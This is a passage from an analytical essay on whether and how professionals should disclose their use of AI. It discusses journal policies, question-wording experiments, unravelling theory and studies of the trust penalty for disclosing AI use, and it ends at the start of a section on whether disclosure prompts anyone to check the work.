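More detail did not make authors significantly less comfortable. They rated their comfort with using each version of the statement from 0 to 10, with 6.7 for the one they wrote unaided, 7.2 for the generated one and 8.0 for the one they had edited. The differences were not statistically significant. Nearly half preferred the edited version, and 29% preferred their own. Some disliked the generated wording, and one said it "sounds like a robot".

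Everyone in the study used the form second, so some of the improvement could come from having already thought about the question. The form also prompts authors for most of the elements that the researchers counted. Nobody compared the statements with records of what the AI had done, so they may be fuller without being more accurate. The participants also weren't submitting a real paper, which makes it easier to be candid. DAISY probably helps authors who are confused or forgetful, but the study can't show that it would persuade someone who wants to hide AI use to disclose it.

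### Should journals stop asking?

Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues once supported mandatory disclosure, but *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025) argues against requiring it for help with revising existing text. They argue that such help is becoming too ordinary to deserve credit, as help from a word processor already is, and that authors can't realistically record which sentences it changed. In their view, a general statement that "ChatGPT was used" doesn't help readers evaluate any particular claim. It may also suggest to reviewers that English is not the author's first language, and so expose the author to bias. They would replace the requirement with optional checkboxes whose answers appear only after publication.

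Hosseini and colleagues also argue that a rule nobody can enforce is superfluous. By that reasoning, journals should stop asking about conflicts of interest, since they can't reliably detect hidden ones either, and few people would accept that. A question can still influence honest authors, and it makes a dishonest answer easier to punish if it is discovered.

Their proposal also depends on a clear line between revising text and creating it, which they think is workable because a model produces whatever the user requests. But the DAISY participant who first reported only grammar edits had crossed that line without saying so, and an author who asks for "clearer" paragraphs may get new claims along with better sentences. Glynn, by contrast, wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because of this difficulty. Springer Nature's new rule comes close to this. It spares authors from judging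 what counts as light, but it will produce many statements from which readers learn almost nothing.

A more sweeping alternative would be to rely on authors' responsibility for accuracy, as New York's courts do with lawyers' briefs. Authors already have this responsibility, and Digital Science's *Dark Matter* points out that disclosure alone doesn't require them to show how they verified the AI's output. Adya Misra came close to this view at the 2026 World Conference on Research Integrity, saying that people need to know only that the authors used AI and take responsibility, and that the rest "seems like a waste of time" (Jones, 2026, *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines*).

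Holding authors responsible without requiring disclosure works less well for research than for legal briefs. A judge can look up every case in a brief, but readers of a paper often can't see the raw data or repeat the analysis. If a model sorted 2,000 interview answers into categories, readers need to know that to judge whether the categories are sound, even if the authors checked some of them. Researchers have always had to describe their methods for this reason, and AI that affects the results is part of the method.

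The draft standard by Weaver and colleagues divides AI uses in a similar way. Authors would have to disclose AI use that substantially shapes or replaces human judgment, or otherwise substantially influences the research or its reporting. The test is whether another researcher in the field would reasonably need to know about it to understand the work or assess its reliability. Spellchecking and polishing would generally be exempt, though several minor uses could together require disclosure. The test still leaves authors to judge their own work, so a journal would do better to turn it into specific questions, such as "Did AI analyse any data?" and "Did AI draft any text?" Authors could answer these without first deciding whether their AI use was important. The journal could withhold answers about writing help from reviewers until it had accepted the paper, which would remove one of the main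 reasons to lie.

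## Whether people ask, and whether they get true answers

A journal can question every author, but a client or patient usually has to think of the question herself. A duty to disclose AI use on request therefore informs only people who ask and get a true answer. A duty to disclose by default has different weak points, because some professionals will ignore it and some recipients will overlook the notice. If P stands for the share of cases in which something happens, the comparison looks like this:

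share informed on request = P(ask) × P(true answer if asked)

share informed by default = P(professional complies) × P(recipient notices)

Suppose that one client in ten asks about AI use and 80% of those who ask get a true answer. Then 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of clients learn about it. If instead disclosure is the default, but only 30% of professionals comply and 70% of their clients notice the disclosure, 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% learn about it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a default rule could inform more clients than a duty to answer, even if most professionals ignored the rule but honoured the duty. More than 26% of clients would have to ask for the duty to answer to inform as many.

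The result reverses when compliance is lower. He and Bu estimated that about 40 academic papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. If professionals complied that rarely with a default rule, fewer than 2% of clients would learn anything from it, and the duty to answer would do better.

The formula doesn't account for how much people care about the answer. People who ask probably care more than people who don't, so the 8% may include many of those who would act on what they learn. The 8% would not include the illustrator who never suspected that her lawyer used AI. The formula also counts a false answer as no worse than silence, although a client who hears "no" may stop wondering whether AI was used.

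Researchers have measured some of these terms much better than others. The best data are on compliance, though most come from academic journals. Experiments have measured how often people answer truthfully, but only on subjects other than AI. Surveys of corporate clients give some idea of how often people ask.

### Who asks about AI

Companies' legal departments should find it easier to ask than almost any other client, because they employ lawyers, buy a lot of legal work and can often set their own terms. Yet ACC Docket's *The Transparency Gap* reports that 59% of in-house lawyers in a 2025 Association of Corporate Counsel survey did not know whether their outside firms were using generative AI on their matters. About 80% neither required nor encouraged firms to use it. Many of these clients knew the technology, since 52% had adopted it themselves, up from 23% a year earlier. They also had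 a financial reason to ask, since most had not yet seen clear savings from their firms' use of AI, according to Everlaw, a legal software company that worked on the survey.

In March 2026, *The great AI disconnect* (Warren, 2026) reported that most corporate legal professionals still did not know whether their outside lawyers used AI on their matters.

Many of these clients seem to think the firm should speak first. Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2026) describes a KPMG survey of 468 general counsel (companies' chief lawyers) and other senior legal leaders, in which 82% expected their firms to track and share their use of AI in client matters. Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) found that two-thirds of corporate respondents wanted their outside firms to use AI, but fewer than 20% required it. Most thought firms should start clearer conversations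 about it. Firms get conflicting instructions from different clients, so they may prefer to wait until a client raises the subject. As a result, according to Thomson Reuters Institute, both sides "remain in the dark about each other's AI goals". A duty to disclose on request does little to change this, because the firm can still wait to be asked.

The closest figure for how many clients raise the subject comes from a survey that NY Daily Record described in February 2026, in which 41% of firms had received direct input from clients on whether to use AI for their projects. A firm needs only one such client to be counted, so the share of clients who raise the subject could be much lower. If every firm had 50 clients, and each client had a 1% chance of raising it, about 40% of firms would have heard from at least one. The input could also have been an instruction, such as a ban on AI, which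 a client can give without learning what the firm does.

None of these surveys covers patients or people with a single legal problem. These people probably ask less often than companies do, for the reasons the UK Supreme Court gave in *Montgomery*: they know less about what to ask, and many find professionals intimidating.

Car sales offer a rough comparison from outside the professions. Fortune (2020) describes a study in which researchers observed 400 negotiations at a large American dealership chain and recorded whether the salesperson revealed the invoice price, which indicates what the dealer paid for the car. Salespeople revealed it early in 30 negotiations, later in 44, only after prodding from the customer in 25, and never in 301. Of the 326 customers who weren't told unprompted, about 8% got the price by pressing for it. That happens to match the invented figure for clients, but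 most of the customers had probably looked up the price already and had little reason to ask, whereas a client can't look up how her lawyer wrote a memo. The counts also don't show how many customers asked and weren't told.

### Why people hold back

Some people don't ask because they don't suspect that AI was used. Others fear that the question will sound like an accusation, especially patients who still need their doctor's help.

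The evidence suggests this fear is sometimes justified. *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on how people respond to different questions. In one, people thought less of someone who asked assertive questions about uncommon bad behaviour. But a face-to-face experiment with a real problem to uncover found no such penalty. People playing hiring managers rated the quality of job candidates who asked a pointed question at an average of 2.86 out of 5, against 2.88 for those who asked a vague one.

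Maurice Schweitzer, who worked on those experiments, later returned to the subject with Einav Hart and Eric VanEpps. The title of their 2021 paper, *The (Better than Expected) Consequences of Asking Sensitive Questions*, is encouraging for anyone who hesitates to ask.

Asking a lawyer about AI may also be getting less awkward, because most lawyers now use it and the question no longer implies that this one is doing something unusual. For many clients, it is more useful to ask whether the lawyer checked the output, but that question is still awkward because it implies carelessness.

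### Direct questions bring out more truth and more lies

People who keep quiet about something often say they would have told the truth if anyone had asked. In *Curtailing Deception*, Schweitzer and Croson (1999) tested the effect of asking in two negotiation studies, one with 80 people and the other with 74 pairs. Direct questions were particularly effective at reducing lies of omission, in which a negotiator misleads the other side by keeping quiet, but they may have increased lies of commission (false statements).

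*How to negotiate with a liar* (Kelman, 2016) cites figures from an article by Leslie John of Harvard Business School. Among negotiators asked directly about a fact that weakened their own position, 61% revealed it and 39% lied. When nobody asked, none volunteered it.

Those are fairly good odds for someone deciding whether to ask, because she would learn nothing by not asking. But the 39% are a serious problem for a duty to disclose only on request. A client who gets a false answer may rely on the work more than if she had never asked. She also can't easily tell the answer is false, since most people are poor at spotting lies.

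Lawyers and doctors may well do better than 61%. Staying silent about AI often breaks no rule, but a lawyer who lies about it breaks the rule against dishonesty and could lose their licence. Schweitzer and Croson also found that solidarity between negotiators reduced deception, and lawyers are usually closer to their clients than negotiators are to their opponents in a bargaining exercise. But a lie about AI is unusually hard to expose. The Program on Negotiation's *Learn How to Detect Lies in Negotiation* summarises Schweitzer and Croson's advice, which is to check the other side's claims independently and get written warranties. A client has no independent way to check who drafted a memo. She can ask for a written answer, though, which is more awkward to falsify than a spoken one and gives her something to show a regulator.

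### How the wording changes the answer

Minson and colleagues compared three ways of asking about a possible problem. A general question doesn't mention the problem ("How are the neighbors?"). A positive-assumption question assumes there is no problem ("The neighbors are quiet, right?"). A negative-assumption question assumes there is one ("How noisy are the neighbors?").

In an online study, 900 Americans imagined interviewing for an internship and answered a question about a bad habit at work, such as taking a sick day when they weren't sick. The researchers didn't know who really had these habits, so they could measure how the question's wording affected what people admitted, but not how many people lied.

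In the next two experiments, every participant had something to hide. In one, 101 people at a business school each played a hiring manager, opposite a job candidate who was secretly working with the researchers. The managers had read that junior staff were still complaining about the firm's abusive culture, and they expected an extra dollar if the candidate took the job. In the other, 219 people tried to sell a used iPod online for a share of the price, knowing that it had frozen twice and lost all its music.

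| Kind of question | Admitted the bad habit | Revealed the staff complaints | Revealed the iPod's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Positive assumption | 18.8% | 39.4% | 61.1% |
| Negative assumption | 28.0% | 100% | 89.0% |

Even though the general question in the hiring experiment opened with a remark that the firm had "had some trouble in the past", most managers didn't mention the complaints and instead talked about things like free coffee and casual Fridays. Similarly, when the buyer asked the iPod sellers "What can you tell me about it?", 93% mentioned at least one good feature, but few mentioned the fault.

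Minson and colleagues think people use a question to judge the person asking it. Sellers rated buyers who presumed a problem as more knowledgeable and more assertive than buyers who asked the general question, and these impressions accounted for part of the difference in how honestly sellers answered. A general question suggests that the buyer knows little and won't press the point.

A client could ask any of the three kinds of question about the lease memo. "How did you prepare this?" is general, "You wrote this yourself, didn't you?" presumes there was no AI, and "Which parts of this did AI draft?" presumes there was. ABA Opinion 512 requires a lawyer who is asked the general question to disclose AI use. But if lawyers behave at all like the iPod sellers, that question is also the most likely to get a pleasant answer that mentions careful research and a senior partner's review but not AI.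 Polite clients will tend to ask one of the first two questions, which are less likely than the third to reveal AI use.

If one client in ten asks, and lawyers are as forthcoming as the iPod sellers, the formula implies that 0.8% of all clients would learn of AI use through the general question and 8.9% through the question that presumes it.

A client has to know something about AI to write the more effective question herself, but someone else can write it for her. A bar association could publish a sample question, and a company could put one in its contracts. A standing question is asked every time, and an expert can choose the wording. A form that says "Describe what AI did in this work, or write 'nothing'" should prompt more disclosure than one that says "Please confirm that you did not use AI".

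These experiments can't give an exact figure for professionals. Small sums were at stake, the buyer and seller were strangers, and nobody had a professional reputation to protect. The participants had also just read the facts they were supposed to reveal, while a law firm's partner may not know that a junior colleague used a model. And a faulty iPod is obviously worth less, whereas a lawyer who considers AI an ordinary tool has less reason to hide it, at least from a client who seems to agree.

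### Professionals who keep quiet

Some people hide their AI use at work. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, one respondent wrote, "I would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools." Another tended not to mention using AI for emails. A third was proud of the work and said AI had helped them think more clearly, but would still be careful about disclosing its use because of the stigma. So professionals may not disclose AI use even in work that they did well and are willing to defend.

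These answers explain why some people keep quiet about using AI, but they can't show how many do. The figures given earlier for researchers and freelancers come closer to showing that. Many of the freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed disclosed AI use only if a client asked.

Those freelancers are the people best suited to a duty to answer, if they do what they told the interviewers. But it is easier to promise an honest answer in an interview than to give one to a client who might then ask for a discount. None of these studies directly questioned workers whose AI use the researchers already knew about. In a fair test, researchers would pose as clients, commission work on a platform that logs AI use, and then ask the workers about that use, varying the wording of the question. That would directly measure P(true answer if asked) for AI use.

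### Why silence should give itself away

An argument from economics suggests that none of this should matter much, because clients can learn what they need from a professional's silence. Sellers with good news have a reason to reveal it, so buyers should assume the worst of sellers who reveal nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

Suppose the quality of professional work runs from 1 to 5, with each level equally common. Professionals know the quality of their own work and can prove it at no cost. Recipients can't see it, so they value the work of anyone who stays silent at the average for silent professionals. At first everyone is silent and that average is 3. Professionals at levels 4 and 5 gain by disclosing, which lowers the average for those who remain, and so on:

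| Levels still silent | What recipients think silent work is worth | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Level 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | Level 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

By the end only level 1 is silent, so recipients can infer that anyone who stays silent is at level 1. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI use, lawyers who wrote everything themselves or checked every line would say so, and clients could assume that a lawyer who said nothing had skimmed an AI draft, so a duty to disclose would be unnecessary.

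The argument depends heavily on disclosure being a small burden. A professional gains by disclosing only if the quality of the work, minus the burden of disclosing, is higher than the value recipients assign to undisclosed work. Suppose the burden is 1.6 points. Professionals at level 5 still disclose, because 5 − 1.6 = 3.4, which is more than the average of 3 for all five levels. Those at level 4 would be left with 2.4, so they stay silent. Once those at level 5 have disclosed, the average for the rest falls to 2.5, still slightly more than 2.4. Professionals at the four lower levels therefore all stay silent, and recipients can't tell them apart.

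Disclosing AI use can take time, because someone has to explain what the model did, and it can reduce trust. A lawyer who thoroughly reworked an AI draft could be in the same position as level 4, with good work to show but more to lose by explaining it than by saying nothing.

Other assumptions fit AI use even less well. Sellers in the model can prove what they disclose, but a lawyer can't easily prove that a memo was written without AI, so a careless lawyer can claim to have written it just as easily as an honest one. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what good news is, but clients disagree about AI. Two-thirds of those corporate respondents wanted their firms to use it, while the illustrator would refuse to pay for it. A firm that keeps quiet might be hiding AI use from one client and a lack of it from another. Silence is easier to interpret if the client wants to know how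 carefully the firm checked the work, since nobody prefers less checking.

### What people make of silence

Even where the assumptions hold, recipients have to draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether they do, using a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who had to act and could not see the information otherwise.

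Senders disclosed favourable information, as the theory predicts, but withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers trusted silence too much instead of assuming the worst. Senders seem to have taken advantage of this, since how much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. So unravelling stopped early, even though the game had none of the uncertainty about whether AI use is good or bad.

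Receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback. A company that hires dozens of law firms and audits some of their work might get enough feedback to learn what a firm's silence about AI means, but a person with one lease problem gets none. Even a regular client may learn nothing, because a firm that never mentions AI won't tell the client when they have guessed wrong about its use.

A summary of this research on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". The meaning of silence about AI use depends on the disclosure rule and how many people obey it. If professionals must disclose AI use only on request, a client who hasn't asked can infer almost nothing from silence. If they must disclose it by default, silence can mislead her. Suppose 80% of lawyers use AI for memos and 30% of those disclose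 it. Of every 100 memos, 24 carry a notice and 76 don't, and lawyers used AI for 56 of the 76. A client who assumed that memos without a notice were written without AI would be wrong about three times in four.

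## What disclosure does to trust

In most experiments, people trust someone less after that person discloses that AI helped with the work, so professionals who keep quiet for fear of losing trust have a reason to. But people lose even more trust when they find out about the AI use another way, so keeping quiet is also risky.

### Schilke and Reimann's experiments

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people judge someone who discloses using AI. More than 5,000 people took part, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. They judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and artists, as well as organisations such as investment funds. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who didn't.

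*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives figures for three of the tasks. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he or she used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. The designers are probably the closest comparison to lawyers and doctors, since their clients also rely on a particular person's skill.

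A smaller follow-up from 2026 illustrates a drop of this size. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and reading a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Participants who saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter reported an average trust in the director of 2.38, about 15% lower than the 2.81 reported by those who saw only a loading symbol.

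The standardised difference (the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of answers) was 0.46. If the answers in each group followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the disclosure would trust the director less than a random person who didn't about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure had no effect. So the penalty is substantial on average, but many people who saw the disclosure still trusted the director more than many who didn't.

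### Why trust falls

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that the person no longer seems to be doing the job in the proper way. Three of the original experiments tested and supported this explanation. The follow-up divided legitimacy into typicality (whether this is how people normally do the job), commitment (whether the person is making an effort) and authenticity (whether the work is sincere).

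In the follow-up, 130 people first imagined an acquaintance in human resources telling them that she used ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six of them thought her disclosure was socially inappropriate in some way. They wrote that using AI wasn't common practice, that she was "taking the easy route", and that relying on it in such a human process could seem insincere. The researchers had asked about her disclosure, but these complaints are about her use of AI, which suggests that people mainly object to what they learn from a disclosure rather than to the act of disclosing.

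In the warehouse experiment, participants who saw the disclosure also rated the director as less typical, less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first notice something unusual and then question the person's effort and sincerity. The data fit this order but don't establish it, because the researchers measured these impressions but didn't vary each one separately.

If this explanation is right, a client can lose trust in her lawyer without finding anything wrong with the memo. She may feel that he put less effort into her case than she had assumed. The explanation also gives a reason to expect the penalty to fade as AI use comes to seem normal and raises fewer doubts.

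### Softer wording, compulsion and exposure

Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output. Ober reports that trust still fell each time. A clinic that adds "AI drafted this message and a nurse reviewed it" to its messages gives patients useful information, but they may trust the clinic less as a result.

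People seem to trust professionals less for disclosing AI use even when a rule requires the disclosure. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a duty to disclose proactively would not protect honest professionals from that loss of trust.

A duty that everyone obeyed might still make the penalty less unfair. In the experiments, the penalty is the gap between trust in people who disclosed AI use and trust in people who didn't. If every lawyer disclosed, clients might trust lawyers in general a little less, but no lawyer would gain an advantage by keeping quiet. The penalty might also shrink. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews research suggesting that people distrust AI-written text mainly when they believe only some of what they are reading comes from AI. Neither benefit would follow from a duty that most professionals ignored, as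 most authors seem to ignore journals' disclosure rules.

Disclosure looks best when the alternative is exposure by someone else. Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector, than when people disclosed it themselves. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) concludes that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy".

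A lawyer who discloses AI use only when a client asks falls somewhere between one who volunteers it and one who is found out. The client might give him credit for honesty, or she might wonder what else he would have left out. A duty to disclose only on request creates this situation, so it deserves an experiment of its own.

### Patients, readers, researchers and clients

The best evidence from medicine comes from Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee in late 2023. Participants read replies to imaginary messages about a medication refill, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors or an AI model had written each reply, which was labeled as human-written, labeled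 as AI-written or left unlabeled. The researchers deliberately mislabeled some replies, so some written by doctors carried an AI label.

On a five-point scale, participants were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the doctors' and felt 0.43 points more cared for. But an AI label reduced satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the human label and no label, which suggests that patients assume a person wrote the message unless told otherwise.

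The label had a much smaller effect than the writing itself. Its effect didn't vary significantly with the seriousness of the topic or the real author, so a labelled AI reply should still score about 0.2 points higher than an unlabelled reply by a doctor. Overall, 78% of participants were satisfied with replies labelled as AI, compared with 81% for unlabelled ones. A clinic therefore has little reason to worry about adding a notice to its messages, at least if patients like the messages themselves.

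The researchers also asked participants to rank five possible disclosures. The most popular was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That wording is fair if Dr. T. wrote the message and software improved it, but it is close to a half-truth if a model wrote the whole draft and Dr. T. approved it. A clinic that chose its wording by popularity could therefore mislead patients.

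In journalism, readers seem to react more strongly. Luca Cian and three colleagues ran two experiments with more than 4,000 people. They published the results in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Labeling a news story as AI-generated reduced trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, according to an article from UVA Darden, the business school where Cian works. The drop occurred whether the story was true or false.

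Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people thought a headline was less accurate and were less willing to share it when it had an AI label, even if it was true and a person had written it. According to Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, this was because people took the label to mean that AI had produced the headline with no human oversight. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with labels of different lengths, trust fell only with the detailed ones, so explaining what journalists did, as the UVA Darden article recommends, may not reduce the penalty. Toff and Simon (2024), in *Or they could just not use it?*, call disclosure a dilemma for news organisations, since readers ask for it but may trust the news less when they get it.

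The clearest exception to the penalty is in research. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 people with machine-learning expertise three versions of papers' abstracts: the original, one edited by a model and one written by a model from the full paper. Some participants knew which version they were reading, while the others had to guess and did no better than chance. The table shows their average trust scores, on a scale from −2 to 2.

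| Version of the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew who wrote an abstract trusted the human-written and edited versions more than did readers who had to guess, but the two groups trusted the model-written version almost equally. When the informed readers compared all three versions of an abstract, 55% chose the edited one. In their comments, readers who had to guess looked for signs of AI, such as odd phrasing, while those who knew paid more attention to whether the abstract gave enough evidence.

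The sample was small, and all the participants had used language models. Unlike Schilke and Reimann, Akpinar and colleagues also asked the uninformed readers to guess whether AI was involved, which gave them a reason to be suspicious of everything. Most people who receive an unlabelled message from a doctor probably have no such suspicion. Disclosure may therefore reduce trust when recipients would otherwise assume that a person did the work, and restore some when they already suspect AI. But Schilke and Reimann found a trust penalty even when people knew AI was involved, which counts against a simple version of this idea.

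It is still unclear whether disclosing AI use by itself lowers a human reviewer's rating of a paper, and Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) knew of no study that had tested this. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, they tested AI reviewers instead, which some conferences have begun to use alongside human ones. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the statement about AI use. None of the six AI reviewers gave significantly different ratings when the statement disclosed help with writing, code or research, but all six gave lower average ratings when it credited AI with the entire paper.

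Three of the six also gave significantly lower ratings when AI had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review. To estimate the consequences, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where one AI reviewer made every decision and only one paper disclosed this kind of use. Where the penalty was significant, disclosure raised the rejection rate among otherwise accepted papers by 8 to 18 percentage points more than a second review alone would have. The effect could be smaller at real conferences, which use several reviewers, but the simulation shows how even a modest penalty can cause a borderline paper to be rejected.

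In law, there seems to be no published experiment in which clients learn that their own lawyer used AI. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) is one of the nearest studies. In its first experiment, 100 people rated how willing they were to act on legal advice from ChatGPT or from British lawyers, and half of them knew which was which. The study found that lay people favoured the model's advice, even though they could tell the two kinds apart. But it did not test the situation of the client with the lease problem, whose lawyer used AI.

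*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) examines how lawyers themselves judge documents they believe AI wrote. Research on judges, summarised in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), found that the public trusted judges who relied on their own expertise more than those who used AI. But people can't choose their judge, and they expect judges to decide cases personally, so this finding may not apply to lawyers. Given how consistent the other results are, lawyers who disclose AI use seem likely to lose some trust, but how much is unknown.

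### Trust in a stranger

Most of these experiments measure what people say about someone they have only just read about. In the warehouse study, for example, participants read a job description and one letter, then said whether they would be comfortable giving the director an important task that they could not monitor. A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years knows much more about that doctor.

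Existing trust could reduce the penalty, because a patient who has had years of good care may give less weight to her doctor's use of AI. Trust could also increase the penalty. A patient may not care how a stranger writes letters, but feel hurt that her own doctor let a model reply when she was frightened. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their results may not apply to established relationships, and suggest testing disclosure in areas such as legal review and medical diagnosis.

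A little evidence suggests that trust can recover. Sahebi and colleagues describe a 2025 study of professionals working together remotely, in which AI-assisted communication lowered trust at first, but suitable openness about the AI later strengthened their relationships. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a test in ten working newsrooms, where disclosure both raised and lowered trust. Such studies are less controlled than an experiment with an invented manager, but more relevant to professionals.

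The Duke survey measured satisfaction, and the study of abstracts mainly measured trust in a text, neither of which is the same as trust in a person. A client could also report 20% less trust in her lawyer on a questionnaire and still follow his advice, because finding another lawyer takes time and money. Nobody can work out from these figures how many clients or patients a professional would lose.

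### Whether the penalty is shrinking

Recent experiments give little sign that the penalty for disclosing AI use is fading among the general public, even though people have had several years to get used to generative AI. Sahebi and colleagues showed 547 people an email or social media post supporting remote work, then told them that the writer had produced it alone, with AI's help or entirely with AI. In results published in April 2026, participants considered the messages involving AI less trustworthy, less authentic and less useful, but they also thought it important to disclose AI use.

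The penalty is also persistent in creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that it survived several attempts to reduce it, and *The authenticity penalty*, an article about the research, reports that it stayed stable over 15 months. The 15-month result is the most direct evidence on change over time, but creative writing is an unfavourable case for AI because readers often care about the person behind a poem in a way that few care about the person behind a lease memo.

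Greater familiarity with AI may not remove the penalty. Schilke and Reimann found the penalty even among people who knew AI well and used it often, although favourable attitudes to technology and a belief that AI was accurate made it smaller. The machine-learning experts who read abstracts may be a better guide to the future, or they may just be unusual. To find out whether the penalty is shrinking, researchers would need to repeat the same experiment with similar people every year or so, rather than compare a designer in one study with a warehouse director in another.

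### Harm or correction

Sometimes people should trust a piece of work less, so a loss of trust is not always a harm. Suppose the client with the lease problem believes 95 of every 100 memos from her lawyer are sound. If only 85 of every 100 of his AI-assisted memos are sound, a disclosure that lowers her estimate to 85 corrects a mistake. If it lowers her estimate to 60, she is too suspicious and may ignore good advice. If 97 are sound because the model catches errors he would miss, a disclosure that lowers her estimate at all misleads her.

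Patients in the Duke study rated the same text lower when it was labeled as AI, even if a doctor had written it. That penalty looks misleading, especially since doctors had checked the AI's replies for accuracy and changed very little. But patients were rating their satisfaction, and a warm, detailed reply can still be medically wrong. Some extra caution could be sensible in an ordinary clinic, where a busy nurse may check drafts less carefully than a research team.

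The news experiments are harder to interpret. A label that lowers trust equally in true and false stories doesn't help readers tell them apart, and it makes them doubt some accurate reporting. But if AI-written stories contain more errors on average, it is reasonable for readers who can't check each story to trust all of them somewhat less. The readers in Altay and Gilardi's study made a clearer mistake. They assumed that nobody had overseen the headlines, which a more accurate label should correct.

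Correcting commas rarely makes work less reliable, so the penalty for AI proofreading may reflect recipients' doubt that proofreading was all the AI did. That doubt is sometimes justified, as with the DAISY participant who at first reported only grammar edits. If heavy users of AI describe their use in the same mild terms as light users, a sceptical reader will discount both accounts.

People also care about more than reliability. Someone who learns that a model drafted a dismissal letter may conclude that the manager took little care over a painful decision, and could be right even if every sentence is accurate. An illustrator who objects to how companies train AI can trust her lawyer less for using it on a memo without misjudging the memo itself. In both cases, disclosure provides a fact that matters to how they see the person who used AI.

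Some of the trust people place in professionals who don't disclose their AI use may rest on a false belief, however good the work is. The Duke patients rated unlabelled messages much as they rated messages labelled as written by a person, presumably because they assumed a person had written them. A clinic that doesn't disclose its AI use benefits from this assumption and has a weak claim to the extra trust. But it does have a fair complaint if patients who learn the truth reject sound advice. The best response then is to give patients evidence of how well the clinic checks its messages.

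### What the penalty does to incentives

A professional who thinks only about trust has to weigh a certain loss from disclosure against a possible larger loss from exposure. If *d* is the trust lost by disclosing, *e* the trust lost through exposure and *q* the chance of exposure, then silence costs less on average when:

*q* < *d* / *e*

The middle of the three figures for *d* from Schilke and Reimann's experiments is 18%. If exposure reduces trust by twice as much as disclosure does, silence is better unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. Even if exposure destroyed all trust, silence would still be better whenever the chance was below 18%. This simplified calculation leaves out fines, professional discipline and conscience. But it shows that the advice to be upfront depends on how often people get caught, and a client who files away a sound memo will probably never find out whether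 AI drafted it.

A duty to disclose only when asked makes waiting even more attractive, because the professional can keep quiet without breaking a rule. Suppose one client in ten asks, and an honest answer reduces trust as much as a voluntary disclosure. Before counting the risk of exposure, waiting then reduces trust by an average of 1.8% per client, compared with 18% for telling everyone. Once a client asks, an honest answer brings the full 18% loss, so the professional has a reason to lie. But the risk of exposure deters lying more strongly than it deterred silence, because anyone who discovers the AI use will also discover the lie.

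The risk of exposure also falls mainly on careless users, so it gives careful ones little reason to disclose. The lawyers in Charlotin's database came to attention because their filings contained false material. A lawyer who checks every citation can use AI for years without giving anyone a reason to look into it. If careful lawyers stay silent, the AI use that clients hear about will come disproportionately from careless ones, which may help the penalty persist.

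A duty to disclose by default makes silence a violation, but it won't change these incentives much without enforcement. Schilke and Reimann warn that if the duty isn't enforced, people who comply lose trust while others avoid the loss. They have suggested AI detectors as one way to enforce it, but detectors sometimes flag text that a person wrote. An author with nothing to disclose could then suffer the greater loss of trust that comes with exposure. Schilke and Reimann also suggest presenting AI use as a normal part of the job, which could reduce the loss of trust but would be misleading if the use was unusual or poorly checked.

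When a company asks every firm it hires what AI did in each piece of work, answering truthfully is less risky because a firm no longer stands out for having raised the subject. An honest firm can still lose business to one that falsely answers "nothing", but the client then has that false answer in writing.

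## Whether disclosure makes anyone check the work

Losing some trust in a piece of work is useful if it leads someone to look for mistakes. A recipient who knows that AI helped produce the work may check it more closely. A professional who has to disclose may take more care, or may take less and leave the checking to the recipient. Researchers have studied how labels affect checking by news readers, programmers and translators. The best evidence on how disclosing affects a person's own behavior comes from experiments on conflicts of interest that didn't involve AI.

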